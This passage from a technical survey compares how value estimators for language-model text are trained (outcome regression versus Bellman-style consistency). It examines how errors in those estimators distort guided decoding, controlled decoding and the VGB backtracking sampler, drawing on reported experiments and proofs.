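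In one example, the response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but had 10 in place of 8. The score fell sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed. Under a strict test, the prefix value would have dropped to zero at the error and stayed there. The recovery can make sense for a preference score, because a list with one mistake is better than a list with several.

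Nikulkov trained on 90 percent of a dataset of about 80,000 response pairs and tested on the rest. The main measure, middle accuracy, is how often the model scores the better response higher given only the first half of each. The table lists middle accuracy first and accuracy on finished responses second, both in percent. ImplicitPRM, the second method, scores text by the ratio of its probability under a preference-trained language model to its probability under the original model.

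| Starting model | Pairwise loss only | ImplicitPRM | λ-targets | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 / 83.9 | 73.6 / 78.2 | 52.6 / 84.0 | 63.5 / 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 / 86.5 | 75.3 / 79.8 | 54.9 / 86.5 | 57.6 / 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 / 90.3 | 78.0 / 83.3 | 64.5 / 89.7 | 78.1 / 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 / 90.3 | 77.8 / 83.0 | 62.0 / 90.0 | 74.3 / 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 / 93.2 | 79.7 / 83.4 | 86.3 / 92.5 | 88.7 / 93.6 |
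| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 / 93.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 | – | 88.9 / 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 / 92.6 | 79.8 / 84.4 | 71.7 / 92.3 | 84.7 / 92.5 |

TCRM greatly improved middle accuracy in the larger models and hardly changed final accuracy. ImplicitPRM was better at the halfway point for three of the Qwen models, but its accuracy on finished responses was 6 to 11 points lower than with the pairwise loss alone.

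TCRM beat λ-targets at every size where Nikulkov trained both, by 2.4 to 13.6 points halfway through the response. A likely reason is that λ was set to 0.95. Halfway through a 500-token response, a λ-target gives the final score a direct weight of about three millionths, whereas TCRM's outcome penalty connects every prefix directly to that score. A λ closer to 1 might have narrowed the gap, but Nikulkov used only one value. However, the λ-target models did better than TCRM in three of five shared comparisons on RewardBench 2, a separate test of finished responses.

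These accuracies depend on the data. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, a Llama model trained with TCRM on those pairs reached 66.1 percent at the halfway point and 72.5 percent at the end. The same method reached 84.6 and 92.1 percent on the main dataset, whose pairs are evidently easier to tell apart.

#### Each penalty alone

Nikulkov also trained Llama 3.1 8B with one penalty at a time, which is the closest any of these tests comes to comparing pure bootstrapping with pure outcome training. Without either penalty, middle accuracy was 53.4 percent and final accuracy was 92.6 percent. The table again lists middle accuracy first.

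| Weight of the penalty | One-step only | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.3 / 92.4 | 77.9 / 92.7 |
| 0.03 | 56.1 / 92.4 | 80.3 / 92.0 |
| 0.1 | 61.1 / 92.4 | 66.8 / 88.3 |
| 0.3 | 67.1 / 92.3 | 73.5 / 88.4 |
| 1 | 75.5 / 91.9 | 68.4 / 72.8 |
| 3 | 82.1 / 91.5 | 65.4 / 79.7 |
| 10 | 76.7 / 87.3 | – |

The one-step penalty has a higher peak accuracy than the outcome penalty, 82.1 percent compared with 80.3, but it lowers final accuracy more. When final accuracy is close to 92 percent for both, the outcome penalty is more accurate at the halfway point, at 80.3 percent compared with 75.5. Neither penalty is clearly better, especially since each result appears to come from a single training run.

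The penalties need very different weights. The outcome penalty achieved most of its gain at a weight of 0.01, while the one-step penalty needed about 3. One-step differences are usually small, which makes their gradients weak. Training also lasted only one pass, a little over 2,000 updates, in which the one-step penalty had to carry information back from the end of responses up to 1,024 tokens long.

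Together, the two penalties reached 84.7 percent accuracy at the halfway point and 92.5 percent at the end. That is better than either penalty alone at any weight. At the same weights, the one-step penalty alone gave 61.1 percent and the outcome penalty alone gave 77.9 percent. Nikulkov chose small weights after seeing that large ones reduced final accuracy, apparently on the same test pairs, so the 2.6-point margin over the best single penalty may be slightly overstated.

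The ablations also cast doubt on Nikulkov's statement that final accuracy falls faster without a stop-gradient. The printed results for the outcome penalty show the opposite. At a weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3 percent with the stop-gradient and 90.8 percent without it. At a weight of 1, it was 72.8 percent with the stop-gradient and 83.8 percent without it.

The captions of the two tables are probably right, though they could be swapped. The table labelled as having no stop-gradient has much smaller gaps between earlier and final scores, as one would expect if training can move both. With a weight of 0.03, the version without the stop-gradient reached 82.0 percent accuracy at the halfway point and 92.3 percent at the end. It almost matched the best halfway accuracy of the one-step penalty and lost less final accuracy.

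#### How close the scores are to expectations

Nikulkov tested whether each earlier score equals the expected final score. Scores for short prefixes were too low on average in the better responses and too high in the worse ones. The bias shrank as the prefixes got longer.

A perfect estimator would show the same pattern, because the test sorts responses by an outcome that is still unknown when the estimator makes its prediction. In the two-token tree, the correct value at the prompt is 0.25, which is 0.75 too low for the responses that pass and 0.25 too high for those that fail. The two errors cancel when weighted by how often each outcome occurs.

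Another of Nikulkov's tests is more informative. If a score is the right expectation, its remaining change up to the end should not depend on its current value. The change tended to be more positive when the score was high, so the predictions stayed too close to the middle. Sorting by outcome would normally lower this correlation, so sorting can't explain the result.

Nikulkov also trained a version of TCRM on math solutions labelled only by their final answers and evaluated it on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a math solution. This version had an average F1 score of 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best competing model trained on outcomes. The strongest models trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

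The missing step labels are probably only part of the reason for this gap. The two leading models started from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, while TCRM started from Llama 3.1 8B. Two step-labelled models that also started from Llama 3.1 8B scored only 28.4 and 26.6. ProcessBench also tests for correctness, not for the chance of success.

### Temporal differences between reasoning steps

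Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, applied temporal-difference training to whole steps of mathematical solutions. Their data came with a label for each step, correct or incorrect. The target for a step combines rewards based on these labels with the network's prediction for a later step:

$$v_t = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n \hat V(s_{t+n}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps to look ahead and $\gamma$ is a discount. The training procedure then clips the target to between 0 and 1, and for the last step it uses the label as the target. The reward $r_t$ also depends on the step's length relative to the longest step. With the published formula and settings, the reward for a correct step falls from 2 to 1 as length increases, while the reward for an incorrect step rises from −10 to 0.

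When $n = 1$, these rewards make nearly every target equal to the step's own label, so bootstrapping has very little effect. A correct step has a reward of at least 1, so its clipped target is always 1, whatever the network predicts next. An incorrect step has a target of 0 unless its length is more than about 80 percent of the maximum, because at shorter lengths the reward is below −1 and no prediction can raise the sum above zero. With $n = 2$ or $n = 3$, a correct step can have a target of 0 if an incorrect one follows it, but this also comes from step labels, not the network's predictions.

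Zhang and colleagues compared their model with two others trained with the same cross-entropy loss. ScalarPRM was trained on a correctness label for every step, and ScalarORM was trained only on finished solutions. Neither used per-prefix regression, which trains a model to predict the final outcome from each unfinished solution. For each of the 500 competition-style problems in MATH-500, each model chose one of 128 or 1,024 finished solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct.

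| Starting model and number of solutions | ScalarORM | ScalarPRM | TDRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 128 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 1,024 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 128 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,024 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 45.6 |

TDRM was ahead in three of the four settings. Its largest lead over ScalarPRM, 2.2 points, amounts to 11 problems. On GSM8K, with 128 solutions per problem, TDRM scored 73.24 percent, ScalarPRM 71.34 and ScalarORM 69.29.

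The lead on MATH-500 also depends on $n$. When choosing among 1,024 solutions, the DeepSeek-based model scored 58.4 percent with $n = 1$, but only 56.2 with $n = 2$ and 56.8 with $n = 3$, which are level with ScalarPRM or barely above it. A figure caption describes the 58.4 result as using $n = 3$, while the ablation lists it under $n = 1$. In a separate version with λ-targets, λ = 0.8 did best, but this comparison used the same MATH-500 problems as the main test.

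A tree search tests the scores of unfinished solutions more directly, because it repeatedly keeps the partial solution with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 23.7 percent in such searches. They highlight the comparison with ScalarORM, which was not trained on unfinished solutions, so much of that improvement may come simply from training on partial text.

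They also report that TDRM's predictions were smoother than ScalarPRM's. The average temporal-difference error was 0.174 for TDRM and 0.281 for ScalarPRM, and TDRM assigned much lower values to the steps that ScalarPRM rated most highly. Like a small Bellman residual, these results don't establish that the predictions are accurate, and they didn't compare the predictions with measured success rates.

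### A correct ranking with wrong probabilities

Most of these tests use only the order of the predictions. Middle accuracy and best-of-$N$ selection depend on which response scores higher, and the GSM8K measure depends on how often correct solutions rank above incorrect ones. As Park and colleagues point out, any order-preserving transformation of the true success probabilities gives the same ranking, however badly it distorts their values.

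In the two-token tree, an estimator could predict 0.45 after A and 0.55 after B, when the true values are 0.1 and 0.6. It would rank the two prefixes correctly, but a sampler that reweights the base model by these predictions would start with B only 34 percent of the time instead of the correct 72 percent.

Measures of calibration can also mislead. Expected calibration error groups similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with its observed success rate. Park and colleagues note that an estimator that always predicts the overall success rate gets a perfect score, even though it can't distinguish any two prefixes.

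The Brier score, the average squared difference between a prediction and the observed label, avoids this problem. As with the squared-error loss, its expected value is the estimator's squared error against the true probability plus an amount that is the same for every estimator. So if two estimators predict the outcomes of the same new texts, the expected difference between their Brier scores equals the difference between their squared errors. One outcome per prefix is enough for this comparison, provided the test has many prefixes and the right writer finished the texts. Sampling many completions from each prefix is necessary only to measure the size of the errors themselves.

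Maystre and colleagues report the negative log-likelihood of the correct category, which has the same useful property. On all four document collections, λ-targets outperformed direct labels on this measure, on accuracy and on ranking at almost all prefix lengths. Because it includes this measure, their text-classification result is better evidence about value estimation than the other experiments' rankings, although the documents were written by people.

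Park and colleagues sampled new completions to check two process reward models. Besides the general optimism described earlier, they found a cluster of prefixes that were scored near 1, meaning almost certain to succeed, but from which the language model almost never reached the right answer. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a network's outputs with one number, was not enough to fix the problem. The study did not compare consistency training with regression, because it started from reward models that others had already trained.

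Chen and colleagues did make that comparison and found that λ = 0.95 was slightly worse than full outcomes, the opposite of Maystre and colleagues' result. But they measured the average absolute error against 20 new completions per prefix, which can favor a wrong prediction over the true value. If a prefix has a value of 0.02, all 20 completions fail about two thirds of the time, so a prediction of 0 gets a better expected score than a prediction of 0.02. The two settings differed by only 0.008 on new solutions, small enough for this effect to matter.

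Maystre and colleagues trained their verifier on balanced pairs, so it couldn't reduce its training loss by learning which problems were hard. Chen and colleagues' networks could, because they were trained on the natural mixture of outcomes. On science questions, their value network had an average error of 0.220 on solutions it had not seen, slightly worse than the 0.215 from predicting each problem's average outcome.

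## Steering generation with an imperfect estimator

Guided decoding produces the same distribution of texts as rejection sampling if the values it uses to rescale token probabilities are exact. When the values are imperfect, the rescaling at each step can introduce a small error, and these errors multiply over the course of the text.

Write $N(s) = \sum_y p(y \mid s)\,\hat V(sy)$ for the expected next value at a prefix. The sampler picks token $y$ with probability $p(y \mid s)\,\hat V(sy)/N(s)$. Multiplying these probabilities along a response and regrouping the terms gives

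$$q(s_T) = \frac{p(s_T)\,\hat V(s_T)}{N(s_0)} \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \frac{\hat V(s_t)}{N(s_t)},$$

where $p(s_T)$ is the base model's probability of the whole response. If the predictions for finished texts match their labels, the first fraction is the intended probability times a constant. The distortion is all in the product, which has one factor for each unfinished prefix after the prompt: its predicted value divided by its expected next value.

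In the two-token tree, suppose the estimator predicts 0.15 after A, where the true value is 0.1, and is right everywhere else. The factor is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 for AB and 1 for BB. The intended probabilities of 0.28 and 0.72 become 0.42 and 0.72 before rescaling, so the sampler writes AB 37 percent of the time instead of 28 percent.

In a long text, much smaller errors are enough to distort sampling. If two 500-token texts should be equally likely, but the first text's factor is 1 percent larger than the second's at every token, the sampler generates the first text $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, times as often as the second.

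A factor common to all texts cancels, so only differences between their factors matter. If every unfinished prefix has a factor of 1.01, texts of equal length keep their correct proportions, but a text 100 tokens longer than another has 100 extra factors and becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to it.

### What consistency protects

If an estimator satisfies the one-step identity exactly, then $\hat V(s) = N(s)$ at every unfinished prefix, so every factor is 1. The sampler then draws from the base model reweighted by the estimator's scores for finished texts, no matter how wrong the values at unfinished prefixes are. The same cancellation makes Meng and colleagues' second bound independent of length.

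Even a perfectly consistent estimator can have errors in its final scores, and they can be serious when acceptance is rare. Suppose 1 percent of the base model's responses pass, and the estimator scores passing texts at 0.98 and failing ones at 0.02. Then $0.0098/(0.0098 + 0.0198)$, or about a third, of the guided sampler's texts pass. Running the real test on each finished text and discarding the failures fixes this, but takes about three attempts per accepted text.

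The product also changes how we should judge the earlier drifting estimator (every prediction 0.0005 above its target) and the jittery one (randomly 0.02 too high or too low). The drifting estimator was far less accurate at the prompt of a 500-token response. But for texts whose true value stays near 0.5 until the last token, its product is always about 1.5, and this shared factor cancels.

If enough next tokens are plausible for their errors to average out in $N(s)$, each factor under the jittery estimator is about 1.04 or 0.96. Over 500 tokens, one standard deviation of the product is then a factor of about 2.4 up or down. The distortion is smaller if the base model is nearly certain of each next token, because neighbouring errors then mostly cancel. The Bellman residual, relative to the size of the value, is a good guide to how much an estimator distorts sampling, even though the residual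 was a poor guide to prediction accuracy.

Drift does harm when prefixes differ in value. With 100 tokens left, the drifting estimator predicts 0.06 for a prefix whose true value is 0.01, and 0.55 for one whose true value is 0.5. These estimates make the second prefix look about nine times as promising to the sampler as the first, when it is 50 times as promising. A residual of 0.0005 per token adds very little to a squared-error loss, but it is 5 percent of the true value when that value is 0.01.

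### Weights that undo the product

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the origin of the logarithmic loss, corrects this distortion during generation. It writes several texts in parallel and, at each step, weights each partial text by $N(s)/\hat V(s)$, the reciprocal of its distortion factor. A further weight at the end replaces the estimator's score for the finished text with the real one. Keeping texts in proportion to their weights corrects the estimator's errors, so with enough parallel texts the result approaches the intended distribution as long as every estimate is positive.

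The number of parallel texts needed still depends on the estimator. If the weights are roughly log-normal, with as much spread on the log scale as the jittery estimator's product, 100 texts are about as useful as 45 drawn from the correct distribution. When weights differ by factors in the hundreds, one or two texts carry most of the weight and the rest contribute almost nothing.

Zhao and colleagues measured the benefit of steering with estimated values on a kind of story the base model rarely wrote. Sampling from the base model and reweighting only at the end generally found no qualifying story. Resampling partial texts by their estimated values worked only with many texts. Choosing each token by the estimated values needed orders of magnitude fewer, and adding resampling made no visible difference. The stories were only ten tokens long, so errors in the estimates had few steps over which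 to multiply.

### Which loss gives the best sampler?

Zhao and colleagues also trained estimators with several losses and measured how far each guided sampler was from the intended distribution. They drew single texts without reweighting, so these measurements include the full distortion.

In the sentiment task, GPT2-Medium continued "I bought this" for ten tokens. The target distribution was the base model's distribution reweighted by a classifier's probability that the text was a one-star review. In the infilling task, a small model trained on children's stories generated 15 tokens between a fixed opening and a fixed ten-token ending. The score of a finished infill was the base model's probability of that ending. An easier version used a two-token infill and a one-token ending.

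Earlier sections covered two of the losses. The soft Q-learning loss trains for consistency in logarithms with full-expectation targets, and FUDGE is per-prefix regression with cross-entropy. The paper's own contrastive loss raises the estimates for prefixes of texts from the target distribution and lowers them for prefixes that the current estimates favour. SIXO, an existing method, trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of target texts from prefixes of base-model texts. DPG trains the sampler directly to imitate target texts, without estimating values.

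The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, averaged over five training runs; lower is better. The first number rises when generated texts are rare in the target, and the second rises when generation misses texts that the target contains.

| Training method | Sentiment | Infilling, 15 tokens | Infilling, 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 | 0.42 / 0.15 |
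| FUDGE | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 | 2.62 / 0.90 |
| Contrastive | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 | 0.47 / 0.25 |
| SIXO | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 | 0.47 / 0.25 |
| DPG | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 | 0.16 / 0.14 |

On sentiment, consistency and regression were each slightly ahead in one direction, but the differences were within the uncertainty of the runs. On infilling, consistency was clearly better. Neither was the best on any task. The contrastive loss did best on sentiment, and DPG did best on both versions of infilling, where exact samples from the target were available for training.

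None of the methods did well on the longer infilling task. The best sampler had a divergence of 13.3, which means that a typical text it produced was more than half a million times as likely as it should have been.

Regression may do poorly at infilling more because of the scale of its loss than because it uses outcomes as targets. If the base model gives each of the ten required tokens a probability of 0.1, the value is $10^{-10}$. A prediction ten times too high adds 5.3 to a squared difference of logarithms, but only about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ to the cross-entropy, which is far too little to train on. The soft Q-learning loss changed both the target and the scale, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Regression in logarithms wouldn't separate them either, because it learns geometric rather than arithmetic means.

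The methods also trained on different prefixes. For sentiment, FUDGE used texts from the base model, while soft Q-learning used texts from its own guided sampler, which it could do because a full expectation is the right target at any prefix. The choice of prefixes still matters a great deal, because a network with limited training learns best about the prefixes it is trained on. In an experiment with a fixed number of samples, the soft Q-learning sampler's divergences on sentiment were 2.09 and 1.76 with approximate target samples and 1.28 and 0.94 with exact ones. With the contrastive loss, the divergences were about 0.7 and 0.6 in both cases.

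### Controlled Decoding: token by token and block by block

Mudgal and colleagues made the first direct comparison of the two methods for steering. Their base model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model, and both estimators started from the same model. They trained one with CD-Q and the other with CD-FUDGE, the squared-error version of per-prefix regression.

They used the estimators in two ways. Token-by-token control uses the exponential weights described earlier. Block-by-block control has the base model write $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats from there. It runs the estimator only once per candidate block, and it can show a user the first block before generating the rest, whereas ordinary best-of-$K$ has to finish all $K$ responses before showing anything.

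Zhao and colleagues point out that picking the candidate with the highest value searches for good text and does not sample accepted text in its natural proportions. In the tree, with exact values and one-token blocks, the text opens with B 51 percent of the time with two candidates and 97 percent of the time with ten. Sampling accepted text in its natural proportions would give B 72 percent of the time.

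#### Longer replies

In the first experiment, Mudgal and colleagues tried to make replies in Reddit conversations longer. The reward was the logarithm of the reply's length divided by 1,024. They chose it because it can be measured exactly, without a learned reward model that the sampler might exploit. They compared methods by how much each lengthened replies for a given divergence from the base model.

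CD-Q and CD-FUDGE performed similarly when steering generation token by token, and both beat DPO and IPO, two methods that fine-tune the language model on preferences. CD-Q was clearly better when steering block by block. With only six candidates per block, it matched the length and divergence of best-of-50 sampling, which generates about eight times as many tokens for a reply of the same length. CD-FUDGE fell well short of this.

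To find out why, they had both estimators predict the length of finished replies. CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, which they suspect explains its weaker block-by-block results. At a finished reply, both losses have the same target, the exact reward, so the target can't explain the extra noise. The noise presumably comes from the shared weights, which in CD-FUDGE also had to fit a random final length at every earlier prefix.

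Noise is especially harmful when the sampler takes the maximum, because a candidate can win when its value is overestimated. Suppose the candidates' true values and the prediction errors are both normally distributed with the same spread. Picking the best of six by prediction then gains only about 71 percent as much as picking by true value, which is slightly more than the gain from picking the best of three by true value.

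The token-by-token tie is harder to explain. The network may make nearly the same error on prefixes that differ in a single token, so the error cancels when they are compared. Blocks of many tokens differ more, so their errors may differ too. Mudgal and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

#### Helpfulness and harmlessness

CD-Q no longer had a clear advantage in the second experiment. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the results against unguided replies. Token-by-token control with either estimator improved little on the fine-tuned baselines. Block-by-block control improved results substantially with both estimators, though neither matched best-of-$K$.

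The estimators were also about equally good at picking the reply that people preferred. CD-Q led by 0.2 points on the test pairs, as reported earlier, and CD-FUDGE led by 0.8 points on the training pairs. With 1,500 pairs in each set, a single accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so both differences are too small to be meaningful. Mudgal and colleagues treat this test as a sanity check that a usable estimator must pass, and suspect that noisy training data made both estimators less accurate than the reward model.

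The remaining experiments mostly used one estimator, so they tell us what guided decoding can do but not which loss is better:

- On summaries of Reddit posts, block-by-block CD-Q beat IPO but not best-of-$K$.
- Choosing blocks with CD-FUDGE for helpfulness and harmlessness also made replies longer. Subtracting a length score kept the length steady, at some cost in quality.
- Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and divergence. The largest block tested was 32 tokens.
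- Guiding a DPO-tuned model with CD-Q reached about the same quality and divergence with eight candidates per block as guiding the original model did with 32.

Another experiment used the CD-Q estimator, without retraining, on different base models, PaLM 2-S for length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. Block-by-block control remained on par with best-of-$K$ in both cases. Although values depend on which model writes the text, choosing a block requires only that the estimator rank a handful of candidates correctly. Models from one family probably agree on which opening leads to a longer reply even if their average lengths differ. The experiment did not include CD-FUDGE, so it doesn't show whether consistency training makes an estimator easier to transfer.

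### Why length may be a special case

Length is unusually well suited to consistency training with full-expectation targets because it is visible in the text of a finished reply. The network can therefore learn the final scores almost perfectly, which gives the bootstrapped targets an accurate starting point. A preference score is much harder to learn. Both estimators fell almost eight points short of the reward model on finished replies, and consistency training would pass such errors back to every earlier prefix.

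The base model's probability for the end marker also gives the chance that a reply ends at the next token. Suppose that probability is 0.02 at every token. The number of tokens left, counting the marker, then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 49.5. Regression has to estimate that mean by averaging outcomes whose standard deviation is nearly as large, while the full-expectation target uses the 0.02 directly at every position. For a test such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, no single next-token probability is as informative.

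*Length Value Model*, the earlier large study of predicting remaining length, found that full outcomes worked better than bootstrapping. This is compatible with CD-Q's advantage on length, because the study's bootstrapped targets followed the recorded text and did not use the probabilities of other tokens. If that difference explains the results, CD-Q's advantage came at least as much from the known probabilities as from consistency.

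*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) steers a model toward several objectives at once by choosing among sampled blocks. It trains one estimator per objective with the CD-FUDGE loss, even though combining that loss with blockwise selection did poorly on length in the earlier comparison with CD-Q. This choice shows only that regression is good enough to build on. Regression is also simpler, since it needs no base-model probabilities during training.

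### Going back when a prefix turns out badly

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, accept that estimates will be wrong and change the sampler instead. They begin with two examples of how ordinary guided decoding fails.

In the first example, the base model writes a string of letters, each equally likely to be *a*, *b* or *c*, and the test accepts any string without a *c*. The estimator is exact except that it overestimates prefixes ending in *a* by a small fraction. If that error is 10 percent, the sampler chooses *a* over *b* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5, so a 500-letter string has on average about 12 too many *a*'s. The total variation distance from the correct distribution (0 for identical distributions, 1 for ones with no overlap) is about 0.4 at 500 letters and about 0.9 at 5,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows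 at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it levels off.

In the second example, the estimator is correct but one token late, so its prediction for a prefix is the true value of the prefix one token shorter. All candidate tokens then get the same score, and guidance has no effect. In the two-token tree, such an estimator would predict 0.25 after either A or B, leaving the first token's probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3. One token later, its prediction does reflect whether the earlier token was a good choice, so a sampler that could still change that token could use this information.

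#### The backtracking walk

Their sampler, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree and walks around it. At each step it stays put with probability one half. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring prefix, chosen in proportion to these weights:

- $p(y \mid s)\,\hat V(sy)$ for adding token $y$, as in ordinary guided decoding;
- $\hat V(s)$ for deleting the last token.

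The odds of deleting rather than adding a token are therefore $\hat V(s)/N(s)$, which is the distortion factor again. Deletion is more likely than addition when the prefix's predicted value $\hat V(s)$ exceeds the expected next value $N(s)$, and equally likely when the two are equal.

We can see why this gives the right distribution by assigning the link between a prefix $s$ and its extension $sy$ a strength of $p(sy)\,\hat V(sy)$, where $p(sy)$ is the base model's probability of writing $sy$. From either end, the walk crosses links in proportion to their strength, so in the long run it visits each point in proportion to the total strength of its links. A finished text has only one link, to the prefix just before it, so its share is $p(s_T)\,\hat V(s_T)$. If the last value is the real label, finished texts appear in exactly the intended proportions, whatever the intermediate estimates are.

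In the earlier tree, suppose the estimator predicts 0.15 after A. The links to AB and BB have strengths of 0.07 and 0.18, which gives the correct probabilities of 28 and 72 percent. When the walk moves from A, it goes back 60 percent of the time, since the odds are 0.15 to 0.1. These returns exactly offset the excess trips to A.

#### What the guarantee costs

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the walk gets close to the intended distribution in about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps for texts of $H$ tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value and that the real test scores the finished texts. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix and need restarting, which brings the total to about $H^3$, but a known modification reduces this to $H^2$. For 500 tokens, $H^2$ is 250,000 steps, compared with 500 for ordinary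 guided decoding. Rejection sampling can take far more steps, since the number may grow exponentially with length.

Estimators trained on data rarely satisfy a bound at every prefix, so a second theorem requires only that the ratio of estimated to true value, and its inverse, be close to 1 on average over prefixes of target texts. It also doesn't need the real test, but its guarantee is much weaker. For 500 tokens, nearly perfect estimates and a failure rate of 10 percent, it guarantees that the sampler underweights texts making up 90 percent of the target distribution by a factor of at most about 240,000. The number of steps now grows with the fifth power of the length. These bounds are too weak to rely on, but the theorem matters because it rules out exponential failure.

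#### Experiments

Rohatgi and colleagues trained value estimators by regression on completions, then compared VGB with ordinary guided decoding and other samplers. On the a-b-c task, VGB diverged less from the correct distribution, and its advantage grew with length. VGB also found passing responses in less time on a task where the value was hard to learn at many positions and obvious at others. That task resembles the case of the late estimator, because errors become apparent a few tokens after they happen.

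The next experiment used a transformer trained on strings of balanced brackets. The strings had mostly square brackets, so the model was poor at completing a prefix made only of round ones. The estimator was trained on 10,000 completions of one such prefix. None of the block-by-block methods, at any block size and number of candidates tested, had both higher accuracy and more varied answers than VGB.

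Results on real code were more mixed. Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB and ordinary guided decoding both applied the real acceptance check at the end, so they differed only in how well they reproduced the natural mixture of valid cases. VGB's error in the length distribution was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for guided decoding, a difference of about two standard errors over 20 runs. The two methods performed equally well on the types of object in the test cases and the number of distinct cases.

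The last task used no trained estimator. The model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e", and the value of a prefix was zero if it contained an "e" and otherwise a constant raised to the number of tokens left. In ordinary guided decoding, this value function acts only as a grammar-style mask that blocks tokens containing an "e". Over a wide range of constants, VGB's sentences were more coherent than those from guided decoding, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, and more probable under a larger Qwen model. Even a crude estimate of how often the base model will break the constraint is therefore useful if the sampler can backtrack.

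To save time, the experiments stopped the walk at the first finished text it reached. This differs slightly from the algorithm in the theorems and can bias the result. In the tree with the overrated A, stopping early gives AB 32 percent of the time, which is closer to the correct 28 percent than the 37 percent from ordinary guided decoding. VGB generally needed more computation than the simpler samplers.

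### Does the training loss still matter?

Consistency matters a great deal with a plain guided sampler, because nothing removes the distortion product. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not grow with length if the estimator is exactly consistent, meaning that its values are the true values for some other test. They add that regression gives no reason to expect consistency, and suggest that this may explain an earlier finding that values implied by a model's own token probabilities steer better than separately trained ones.

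CD-Q doesn't produce exact consistency either. It reduces absolute residuals, and only at prefixes in the training data, whereas the sampler depends on relative residuals at the prefixes it reaches. DiNADO-Hard built in exact consistency but learned the labels less well.

With the real test at the end, backtracking and reweighting both approach the right distribution, whichever loss was used to train the estimator. The loss determines how long that takes. In the first theorem, estimates that may be off by a factor of two multiply the number of steps by 16, compared with 1.5 for estimates within 10 percent. In sequential Monte Carlo, uneven weights increase the number of parallel texts needed. The logarithmic consistency loss penalises that unevenness, so it is the natural choice there, although the contrastive loss gave better samplers in most of Zhao and colleagues' tests.

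Correction can't compensate for every estimator's errors. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient sampler is guaranteed to succeed when only the absolute error of the values is bounded. Squared-error training controls only absolute error, whether its targets are outcomes or the network's own predictions. When acceptance is rare, the scale on which the loss measures error may therefore matter more than the choice between regression and Bellman consistency.

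Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when standard training meets the conditions for efficient correction, and whether another loss would suit backtracking better. They trained all their estimators by regression, and Zhao and colleagues compared losses on texts drawn without correction. A direct test would run the same corrected sampler with an estimator trained by regression and with one trained for Bellman consistency, then count the tokens each needs to reach a given accuracy.
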